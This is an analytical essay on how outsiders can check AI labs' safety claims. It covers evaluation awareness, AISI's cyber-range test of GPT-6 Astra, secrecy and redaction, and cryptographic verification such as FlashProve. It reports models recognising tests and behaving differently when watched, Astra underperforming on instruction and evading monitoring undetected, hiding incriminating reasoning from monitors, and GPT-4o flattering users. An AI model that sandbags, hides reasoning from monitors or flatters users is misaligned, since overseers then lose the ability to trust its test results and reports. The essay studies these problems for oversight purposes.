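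Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each transcript, and a second model scored the transcript for test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connected awareness to a concrete choice the model made. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts scored that high, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap, because the 43% might consist mostly of harmless choices, such as remarking that a scenario looks artificial, or it might include many cases in which the model would otherwise have misbehaved.

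In 2025, Anthropic measured how test awareness affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour by rerunning test scenarios while suppressing the internal activity associated with that awareness. Misbehaviour became somewhat more common.

Auditors could also study models in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors need both samples of ordinary use and safety tests, since ordinary use rarely includes the extreme situations that safety tests examine.

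### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Failing to find a danger would be weak evidence of safety even if models never recognised tests. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 incidents over a million uses.

A passed safety test is even weaker evidence when the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that a harmless model would always pass the test. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the auditor's estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous model would usually recognise the test and pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 17%, even though the lab would publish the same clean result.

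Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar weakness, because a model might deliberately do badly. OpenAI's researchers instructed Astra to underperform and evade monitoring, and found that it could do so undetected. This makes a low score less reassuring, although it does not mean that Astra underperforms on its own initiative. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

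Full transcripts help because a score doesn't show why a model passed or failed. A model that doesn't complete a harmful task may have judged the request wrong, suspected a trap or been stopped by a broken tool. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the system card that gives this result also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so part of the difference may be due to misbehaviour that the monitor no longer catches. Transcripts record the model's actions, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran, so an auditor could look for misbehaviour that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

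OpenAI added a few examples of Astra's reasoning to the card after publication. These examples show what a category means, but outsiders need the complete set to check how often the behaviour occurred and whether the flags were right. For tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, publishing complete transcripts could help attackers, so an auditor bound by confidentiality may have to read them instead.

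### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a test that found a dangerous capability in two models. The test used AISI's Zero Energy range, which simulates the computer network of a company doing sensitive research. The models had to take control of the research part of the network without human help, and AISI had not planted a way in for them to find. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

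AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) notes that the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin also gives these figures, but someone who read only the headline would think the attack was about three times as fast as it typically was.

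AISI's most important caveat is that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login details, but AISI describes their starting position as assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test therefore showed that they could get from a foothold inside the network to control of its most sensitive part. Without this disclosure, readers would conclude that the models had broken into a hardened network from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

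The error matters more for AISI's conclusion about OpenAI's safety rating than for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the same range, presumably with the same head start. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, and one criterion is the ability to carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI considers its results to support the rating. They do for most of the attack, but the head start leaves some doubt about the first stage.

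*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several other conditions from AISI's technical report that limit what the result means. No person or AI was defending the network, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid being caught. AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through.

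GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run is missing because an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Counting it as a failure would lower the success rate only from 100% to 92%. Chance adds more uncertainty than the missing run, since a model with a true success rate of 76% would succeed in all 11 completed runs about 5% of the time.

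AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the models, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. Similarly, AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures do not establish that it lacks the ability.

### Could an outsider repeat the tests in system cards?

Outsiders can't rerun Zero Energy unless AISI gives them access, and many tests in labs' own system cards have the same limitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes Bio-Probe, an exploratory test of whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of how it built the test. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, published eight days earlier, contains the test-awareness scores that cheema criticised.

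| Needed for a repeat | Bio-Probe (OpenAI) | Test-awareness score (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics | Transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit |
| Access to the model | Ordinary queries | Internal activity as well as answers |
| Scoring | Compare each predicted probability with the experiment's result | A judge model applies a 10-point scale |
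| Main obstacle | The results are secret | Only Anthropic can grant the access |

Bio-Probe would be much easier to repeat. Once the academics publish their experiments, OpenAI could release the questions, and anyone with access to the same version of GPT-6.2 could run them. Later models may have trained on the published results, so OpenAI would need to keep the old version available. With only 21 experiments, the result would also be imprecise. A score of 70% on 21 independent yes-or-no questions has a standard error of ten percentage points.

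Ordinary customers don't have the access needed to repeat Anthropic's measurement. Anthropic could still release a random sample of the transcripts, with the internal readings and the judge's scores, so that outsiders could check whether the judge applied the scale sensibly. Chaudhury found that many labs' claims came without access to the test's context, and releasing the sample would address this only for the scoring.

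Both companies' cards also contain tests that outsiders can at least partly repeat. In the Mythos 5.2 card, METR judges the model to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Outsiders could try the speedrun but would have to trust the rest. The GPT-6 Astra card reports results on HealthBench, whose medical conversations and marking criteria OpenAI made public in 2025. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the test. An outsider could have noticed the error by running the public questions, which would not be possible with a secret test.

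## What security and commercial secrecy rule out

Publishing some tests, models and training data would do real harm, unlike publishing HealthBench. "Security" and "confidentiality" cover at least six different harms, and a lab can prevent most of them while publishing much of the evidence for a claim.

| Harm | Artifacts affected | Does the harm fade? | What usually suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the model | Weights, checkpoints | Slowly, as other models catch up | Restricted access |
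| Attackers get usable instructions | Weapons-related questions and answers, jailbreak prompts | Hardly at all for weapons; quickly for a jailbreak the lab has blocked | Redaction, with restricted access to the full version |
| Attackers learn of an unpatched flaw | Hacking transcripts, reports on gaps in a lab's own defences | Yes, once people install the fix | Delay |
| Private information gets out | Training data, users' chats | Rarely within a person's lifetime | Redaction for a few documents, restricted access for large collections |
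| Test questions leak | Benchmark questions and answers | Yes, when the benchmark retires | Delay |
| Competitors catch up | Training code, methods, data recipes, the model's reasoning | Yes, over weeks or years | Delay or restricted access |

Many of the missing details that outsiders most want are not in the table. Publishing the basic settings that Reuel and colleagues found missing, such as the limit on answer length, would not help a thief or a terrorist.

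### Matching the restriction to the harm

Model weights are the clearest case for secrecy. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, point out that someone who steals a weight file can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing any research. Redacting the weights doesn't help, because a model with missing parts doesn't work properly. But an auditor can test most claims about a model's behaviour by running it on the lab's own machines.

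Redaction works well for dangerous instructions because the claim is usually about how good the model's answer was. Readers can understand that claim without seeing the answer, but they need someone they trust to have read it.

A lab mostly has to wait until flaws are patched before publishing their details. If its model finds 500 flaws in widely used software, the lab can publish the number at once and the details after the software's makers have fixed them. The same applies to flaws in a lab's own safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the risk report, Anthropic withheld its description of certain monitoring weaknesses to keep it out of search indexes and training data. That is sensible, since a future model could learn from the description how to avoid the monitor, but the reason is much weaker once Anthropic has fixed the weaknesses.

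Publishing a single file can cause several kinds of harm. A transcript of a hacking test might contain an unpatched flaw, a secret test question and reasoning that a competitor would like to copy. The lab could redact the flaw until it is fixed and the question until the benchmark is retired. Withholding the whole transcript for as long as its most sensitive line requires is easier, but it keeps much more information from outsiders.

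### Trade secrets and distillation

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers methods, processes, designs and code, in whatever form the owner keeps them. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, notes that Congress replaced a reference to "the public" with one to people who could profit from the information. A training trick that every rival lab already uses is therefore not a trade secret, even if nobody else has heard of it. A new combination of known techniques can qualify, however.

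Publishing a trade secret normally ends its protection for good, but showing it to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement normally doesn't. Trade secrecy is therefore a much stronger reason not to publish a method than to keep it from an auditor. It is also a stronger reason to withhold a training recipe than to withhold the number of problems a model failed to solve, although knowing what doesn't work can save a competitor money too.

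Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone else finds the same thing or something better. A lab could reasonably keep a new method secret for a year, but it would have a weaker case for keeping the evidence about a retired model secret for ten years.

Distillation has made even a model's answers commercially sensitive. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes it as training a smaller, cheaper "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Labs routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is about competitors who do it without permission, as Anthropic accused DeepSeek and others of doing in February 2026. Courts have not settled how trade-secret law applies, and a lab would struggle to argue that answers it sells to the public are secret.

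A reasoning trace, the written reasoning behind an answer, fits the definition better because labs do try to hide it. A model trained on another model's outputs can learn more from worked solutions than from bare answers, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls these traces a prime target. The brief also warns that the copy may have the original model's abilities without its safeguards. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that leading providers now conceal the traces to protect intellectual property and to limit leaks of other information.

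Distillation harms labs, but the harm is easy to exaggerate. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who accused Chinese entities of extracting American models on an industrial scale, also said that the copies fall short of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that several other factors matter at least as much to Chinese labs' progress, including their own engineers' innovations.

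Auditors want the same traces as distillers but need far fewer of them. A random sample of 400 transcripts is enough to estimate how often a behaviour occurs to within about five percentage points, while the Frontier Model Forum says that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can get. Someone would have to read the sample before release, since traces can contain private data and hidden instructions. For most safety claims, the threat of distillation does not justify withholding every trace.

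### The four options in AI 2040

Some people think labs should publish their methods as well. AI 2040, a 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI development. It compares four levels of openness for the research and gives rough estimates of the percentage of algorithmic progress (better ways of building and training models) that would leak under each.

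| Option | What leaves the research site | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms, code and documentation, but not weights or much of the training data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, possibly redacted; weights sent to the data centres that serve customers; the researchers themselves | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Weights only, since researchers and auditors stay inside | 14% |
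| No large-scale AI research | Nothing new to leak | Not applicable |

Under total research transparency, anyone could rent computing power at the research site and run experiments on the newest models, much as the lab's own staff do. The estimated share of progress that would leak is below 100% because some progress consists of huge datasets, not all of which would become public.

The AI Futures Project prefers this option because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. At present, the only experts who know enough about a new model to advise a government work for the company that the government is trying to regulate. If the research were public, academics and rival labs could check the company's argument that its model is safe, and many more people could work on making models safe. Training a hidden loyalty into a model would also be much harder. And companies would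 have less reason to race for a better algorithm if competitors could see it straight away. The group admits that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results. It also expects the leading labs and much of the US government to oppose the plan.

The leak estimates are guesses, and the group says its members are not security experts. The design of the options almost guarantees the order of the three numbers, but the argument depends heavily on the gaps between them. By these estimates, filtering cuts leaks by only 30%, a small benefit in exchange for giving up public scrutiny. If filtered transparency leaked 20% instead, it would cut leaks by 70%, and the choice would be much harder.

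RAND's report gives some independent support for a high figure. The 20 experts it drew on rated human routes, such as spies and careless conversation, as highly feasible for attackers of every skill level. Some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to leak through an overheard phone call. To protect its algorithms from the most capable states, a lab might need isolated buildings, travel restrictions and on-site housing, possibly with government help. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs can reduce leaks substantially with ordinary precautions, and they take no position on which methods labs should keep secret.

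The plan also depends on an agreement that doesn't exist. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan lets each country see the other's research and destroy its computing power, but includes no other procedure for settling disagreements. The critic expects governments to be reluctant to sign, but still favours public knowledge of how companies train their models. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that China's political system is suited to radical transparency or independent auditing. Without an agreement, a lab that published everything would give its methods to competitors who shared nothing in return.

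The weights must also stay secure while almost everything around them is public. The plan would defend them partly by capping the data leaving the research site at about one megabyte per second. This would slow a thief down, but using the whole allowance, they could still copy out a one-terabyte weight file in about 12 days. The plan would also copy everything that leaves to a public database, where somebody might notice the theft, but a thief could try to disguise the file as ordinary research data.

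### The case for keeping methods secret

A published method is available to everyone, including covert projects and less careful labs, and nobody can take it back. The AI Futures Project accepts that algorithms would probably reach covert projects under its plan. For those who want to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task), this is a nearly decisive objection.

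Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most developed version of the case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring above 10^22. But better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval or monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, was worth about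 two years of ordinary progress.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, and Article VIII of their draft would also ban publishing it. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep these narrow. Enforcement would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is less optimistic about bans because it expects better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Scher and colleagues want a ban for much the same reason.

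The AI Futures Project answers that regulators would discourage dangerous lines of research before they produced anything and steer companies towards improvements that don't spread easily. This is the weakest part of its argument, because researchers often don't know which experiment will produce a much more efficient method, and the method could already be public by the time outsiders object. Still, sharing a method only between Washington and Beijing would not stop either government from using it in a covert project. Secrecy is more useful against small groups and third countries than against the two governments most able to build such a system.

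### What secrecy hides

Labs make honest mistakes, and secrecy stops outsiders from correcting them. This weakens the case for secrecy, which assumes that the people who know the secrets will use them well. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, policy researcher Peter Wildeford complains that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". One mistake the article describes is an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, which outside experts might have spotted.

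If only the company knows how it trained a model, regulators too have to ask the company what the risks are, and can ask only about risks they have already thought of. Ajeya Cotra of METR describes this problem in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, and could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the answers. Once they could talk to others, new considerations came up immediately.

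Cotra also concedes that total transparency would make companies lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States lose much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors.

For now, Scher and colleagues' argument seems a good reason not to publish a much more efficient training method, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of questions in a safety test, the threshold for passing, or an account of how a monitor failed last year. Disclosure is harder to decide when the method is itself the safety concern, such as a design that lets a model reason in a form people can't read. A regulator needs to know the method in such cases, even if the public doesn't.

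### Redacting one safety finding

Redaction can easily remove more than it needs to. The table of contents in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one section only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell what it was about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company removed one incident completely from its August report, although Claude had rated it among the most informative in its own review. Either cut may have been necessary, but readers can't judge how much evidence they have lost.

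*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a better practice for tests of chemical and biological risk. A lab may leave hazardous details out of its report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body. The report should still show at least one test question, redacted where necessary. The paper's sample question hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but readers can see what kind of task it was, roughly how much text is missing and how hard the question was compared with the rest. An outsider who sees both the full and redacted versions can also judge whether the redactions are justified. METR did this for an Anthropic risk report in 2025 and found the redactions justified on balance.

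Suppose a lab's internal report contains this finding, which is invented but borrows its 60% threshold from an example in STREAM:

> We removed the safety training from Model M, version 2.1, by the method in Appendix A. We then gave it the 400 questions in Appendix B about why laboratory work with Virus X fails. Before the test, we decided that a score below 60%, the average for science students, would rule out expert-level help. The model scored 54%. We conclude that it cannot give expert-level help with this work.

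The lab can remove the name of the virus, the questions and answers, and the method for stripping out the safety training. The public version would read:

> We tested Model M, version 2.1, without its safety training, on 400 questions about why laboratory work with a dangerous virus fails. Before the test, we decided that a score below 60%, the average for science students, would rule out expert-level help. The model scored 54%. A government institute has read the questions and answers, and confirms this description and the score.

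The public now has to trust the institute about the questions, but the claim is still testable. The institute could repeat the test, and other biologists could write similar questions and ask the lab or the institute to run them on version 2.1. Readers can also calculate that, with 400 independent questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 59%, just below the threshold.

Further cuts would do much more damage, without making anyone safer:

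- Without the number of questions, readers can't calculate that interval. If there had been only 50, it would run from 40% to 68%, and the result would not rule out expert-level help.
- Without the version number, nobody knows which model to test again.
- Without the statement that the safety training was off, a low score might mean only that the model refused to answer.
- Without the threshold, and the fact that the lab chose it beforehand, 54% could count as either a pass or a fail.

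A lab that made all four cuts, and dropped the score as well, might publish this:

> Our evaluations found that Model M does not provide meaningful help with biological weapons.

This sentence hides no more about the virus than the public version did. But it doesn't define "meaningful help", so if another team tested the model and got 75%, the lab could still say its claim was true.

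## Cryptographic and hardware proof that a disclosure is about the real system

Even if the lab publishes the fuller statement about Model M, readers have to take its word that version 2.1 is both the model it tested and the one it now sells. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies they examined gave outsiders a way to confirm this.

Releasing more material doesn't necessarily help. In 2026 SpaceXAI, the company behind the social network X, invited Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, to help release X's "For You" recommendation engine, which picks the posts that users see. Tang wrote in August that releasing the weights alone could create a risk of fraud, presumably because spammers could test their posts against them. It would also leave outsiders unable to tell which system the company had released.

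### Tang's replayable safety case

A safety case, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), is a report that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Tang objects that outsiders who read one can't confirm that the inspectors tested the system now in use, or that the transcript is complete. Tang wants safety cases that other people can replay, and proposes three steps:

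1. The lab makes a hash part of each deployed version's name, and runs the model deterministically, so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. The lab runs the system card's tests inside secure hardware, which produces a permanent record of the complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs, and a signed statement of what ran.
3. The lab puts an identical copy of the system in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for publishing it, for example once public models already exceed it on every risk that the lab tracks. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs can link particular outputs to the hidden model.

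The escrow is the most original part. A lab that exaggerated a test result would know that anyone could rerun the test on the real model in a year or two. But someone has to decide when public models have caught up on every risk, and a lab that wanted to delay could keep finding a risk on which they hadn't. Escrow also creates another copy of the model that could be stolen.

### Commitments and logs

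The hash in Tang's first step is the kind of code that Sutherland published for the Riemann files. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, which change unpredictably if a single bit of the file changes. A lab can also use it to commit to a message m without revealing it. The lab picks a random number r and publishes

c = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Later the lab reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c.

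The random number r keeps the message m secret. Suppose m is a test score between 0.0% and 100.0%. Without r, a rival could hash all 1,001 possible scores almost instantly and see which one matches c. Putting 256 random bits in front of the score creates far too many combinations to try. The lab also can't substitute a different message later, because nobody knows how to find a different r and m that give the same c. The outsider has to trust only the hash function and the public record of when c appeared.

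A dishonest lab can get around a commitment scheme by making several commitments. Before a test, it could publish separate commitments to pass marks of 50%, 60% and 70% in three obscure places, and later open only the one that suits the result. It can also refuse to open a commitment.

A signed append-only log makes this harder, because it puts all the commitments in one sequence. The hash of each entry includes the hash before it:

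hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ).

The lab signs the latest hash with its private key and gives it to outsiders. If the lab later altered or deleted an old entry, every hash after it would change, and anyone who had kept a signed hash could prove the tampering. Large logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a log of a million entries contains a given entry. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose fraudulent website certificates.

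The lab might still show one log to a regulator and another to journalists, so independent witnesses need to compare the signed hashes. A more basic weakness is that a log contains only what someone enters. The best remedy is to log each test before it starts, when nobody knows the result, so that a missing result is visible. If OpenAI had logged its roughly 4,000 mathematics problems this way, outsiders could have confirmed that it counted every logged failure, though they could not have ruled out unlogged attempts.

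### Reproducible builds and attestation

A hash of the weights identifies only part of a system. The same weights can behave differently with another hidden prompt or a weaker safety filter, so the hash should cover the prompt and filter too. Tang compares this to an operating system, whose publisher can list the hash of every component in a software bill of materials. Two copies with the same list have the same content.

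A reproducible build connects such a hash to source code that people can read. The developer publishes the code, the exact compiler version and the build instructions. Outsiders compile the program on their own machines and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the files are identical, and the developer's copy contains nothing that is absent from the source, unless the compiler is compromised. Builds often fail to match for trivial reasons, such as a tool that writes the current time into the file.

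This works for the software that runs a model but not for the weights, because rebuilding the weights would mean repeating the training. A hash depends only on the exact bytes, so a harmless conversion of the weights to a smaller number format changes it as completely as swapping in another model does.

Even a perfect match doesn't show what is running in the lab's data centre. Attestation addresses this with a secret key that the manufacturer puts in the chip:

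1. The outsider sends the machine a new random number.
2. The hardware hashes the program and model it has loaded, and signs that hash together with the random number.
3. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hash with the one the lab published.

The random number prevents the lab from replaying an old answer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting held by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, reports that modern processors and some AI chips can already attest that nobody has tampered with the code and that the expected model is loaded.

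The same hardware could run the kind of audit that Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described at the workshop, in which auditors and developers keep their tests and models secret from each other. Epoch AI or AISI could then test a model without having to trust the lab not to use the questions later.

Attestation requires trust in the chip's designer, its manufacturer and how they manage their keys. It also offers limited protection against physical attacks, which is a serious weakness because the lab whose honesty is in question often controls the building. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. Anyone holding such a key can sign statements about programs that never ran. Tamper-detecting enclosures would help. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current systems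 are typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

### Recomputing a sample

Someone with a trusted copy of the model can check the lab's outputs without trusting the lab's hardware. The lab logs every prompt and output, with the settings and random seed. The checker runs a random sample of the logged prompts through the trusted copy and looks for differences in the outputs. Checking 1% of responses adds at most about 1% to the computing bill, and usually less, since a model can process an existing reply in one pass instead of producing it token by token.

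However, the checker needs the weights, so a lab will allow this check only by an auditor it trusts or on a machine that both sides control. Everyone else has to trust the auditor and trust that the log is complete.

Honest runs can also differ because of rounding, as in training, and because small differences can change which parts of the network some models route a token to. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the reply. The checker can allow for this by measuring how probable the logged reply is under the trusted copy, instead of requiring identical text. But too loose a tolerance would let through a slightly compressed, cheaper version of the model. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype that overcomes the problem of differing outputs.

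### Zero-knowledge proofs

Outsiders can check a lab's zero-knowledge proof about a model without access to the model's weights. *zkLoRA* (2025), a paper on proofs about training, lists the three properties of these proof systems. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

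It may seem odd that anyone can check a huge calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns takes 125 billion multiplications by the standard method. To check a claimed answer C, a verifier can pick a random list of 5,000 numbers, x, and test whether

A(Bx) = Cx,

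which takes only 75 million. If C is wrong, a random x will almost certainly expose it. Practical proof systems use more elaborate checks, in which the verifier never sees the weights, but they exploit randomness in a similar way.

A prover who knew x beforehand could construct a false C that passes, so the prover has to commit to C first. The prover then computes x by hashing that commitment, which avoids a live exchange of messages and produces a file that anyone can check later. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a SNARK, or a zkSNARK if it is also zero-knowledge.

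Producing a zero-knowledge proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than running the model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) nevertheless converted a DeepSeek model into a form that such proofs can cover, with proofs of constant size. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another system that proves a language model's computation from start to finish.

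Some of the fastest reported results are hard to check. Attestable, a company that sells such proofs, reported 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that, as of 12 August, the company had released nothing that would let outsiders rerun the benchmark. It also had not said which proof system it used, so nobody could review that system's soundness.

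### FlashProve

Anthropic took the opposite approach with FlashProve, a research prototype released on 2 November 2026 with its code, a technical report and formal proofs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the problem from the user's point of view. A routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the replies, and users can't reliably tell where a reply came from by its quality. Rinberg and Alex Allain of Anthropic built the system with colleagues from institutions including EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and the company StarkWare.

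FlashProve works in two phases, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report. First, the provider encodes the model's weights and publishes a commitment to them. Later, for each request, the prover recomputes the model's work, records every operation, including matrix multiplications and rounding, and produces a proof that these operations used the committed weights, followed the rules and led to the given output. The user checks the proof using the commitment, the input and the output. The weights and intermediate values stay hidden, but the model's architecture does not.

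The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts. Each of these layers uses one of the 128 per token, plus another expert that every token uses, so only about 17 billion parameters are active at a time. FlashProve saves work by proving only the active part. It also proves that the model chose the right experts, without revealing which ones they were.

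Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and 孙 give these results for one H100 with 24 processor cores and requests of 1,024 tokens:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per 16 million or so requests |
| User's one-time download | About 6.5 MB |
| Proving one request alone | About 58 seconds |
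| Proving 24 requests together | About 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds each |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with running the model | 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

Batching helps because the requests share part of the commitment check. A batch of 64 was slightly faster still, at 123 tokens per second, but that setting is unreliable on chips with 80 GB of memory, according to Anthropic's performance guide as reported in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

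The speed of 110 tokens per second includes both prompt and output tokens. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token, confirming that it was the model's highest-scoring choice. When the researchers checked every token of the replies, it took no measurably longer. The speed in that test was about 39 tokens per second, counting only reply tokens.

An earlier open-source system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove about 1,000 tokens of the same model. It ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine far weaker than an H100, which explains part of the difference. VerInf's proof was also 93.6 gigabytes, about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's. Hardware doesn't explain that gap, but the two systems did not prove exactly the same thing.

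#### Who checks the checker

A mistake in a proof system can be worse than no proof, because users stop looking for other evidence. Lean's *ArkLib*, a page about a library for verifying such systems, warns that a soundness bug could let an attacker forge proofs of false statements. The danger was greater than usual for FlashProve because Claude helped build it, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

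The team therefore stated and proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean. It also wrote two verifiers. The Lean verifier is slow, but the team proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ verifier is fast enough for daily use but has no formal guarantee. The two agreed on every test proof, which doesn't rule out a forged proof that only the C++ verifier would accept. The prover has no formal guarantee either, but that matters less for soundness because a faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement.

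According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them, as Buzzard recommends for a famous theorem. The release includes an interactive tool for this.

#### What the prototype can't do yet

FlashProve proves a response only after the provider has sent it. Users do not have to wait for the proof, but they may act on a tampered response before the proof exposes it, and a later check cannot undo a leak.

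The other limits are about how closely the test resembles a commercial service. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists three:

- A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words. The hidden instructions of a commercial chatbot can be longer than that.
- The proof covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while providers normally run models with floating-point numbers. Rounding differences could make an honest reply fail the check unless the provider serves the whole-number version.
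- The proof assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Chatbots usually pick at random among the likely ones.

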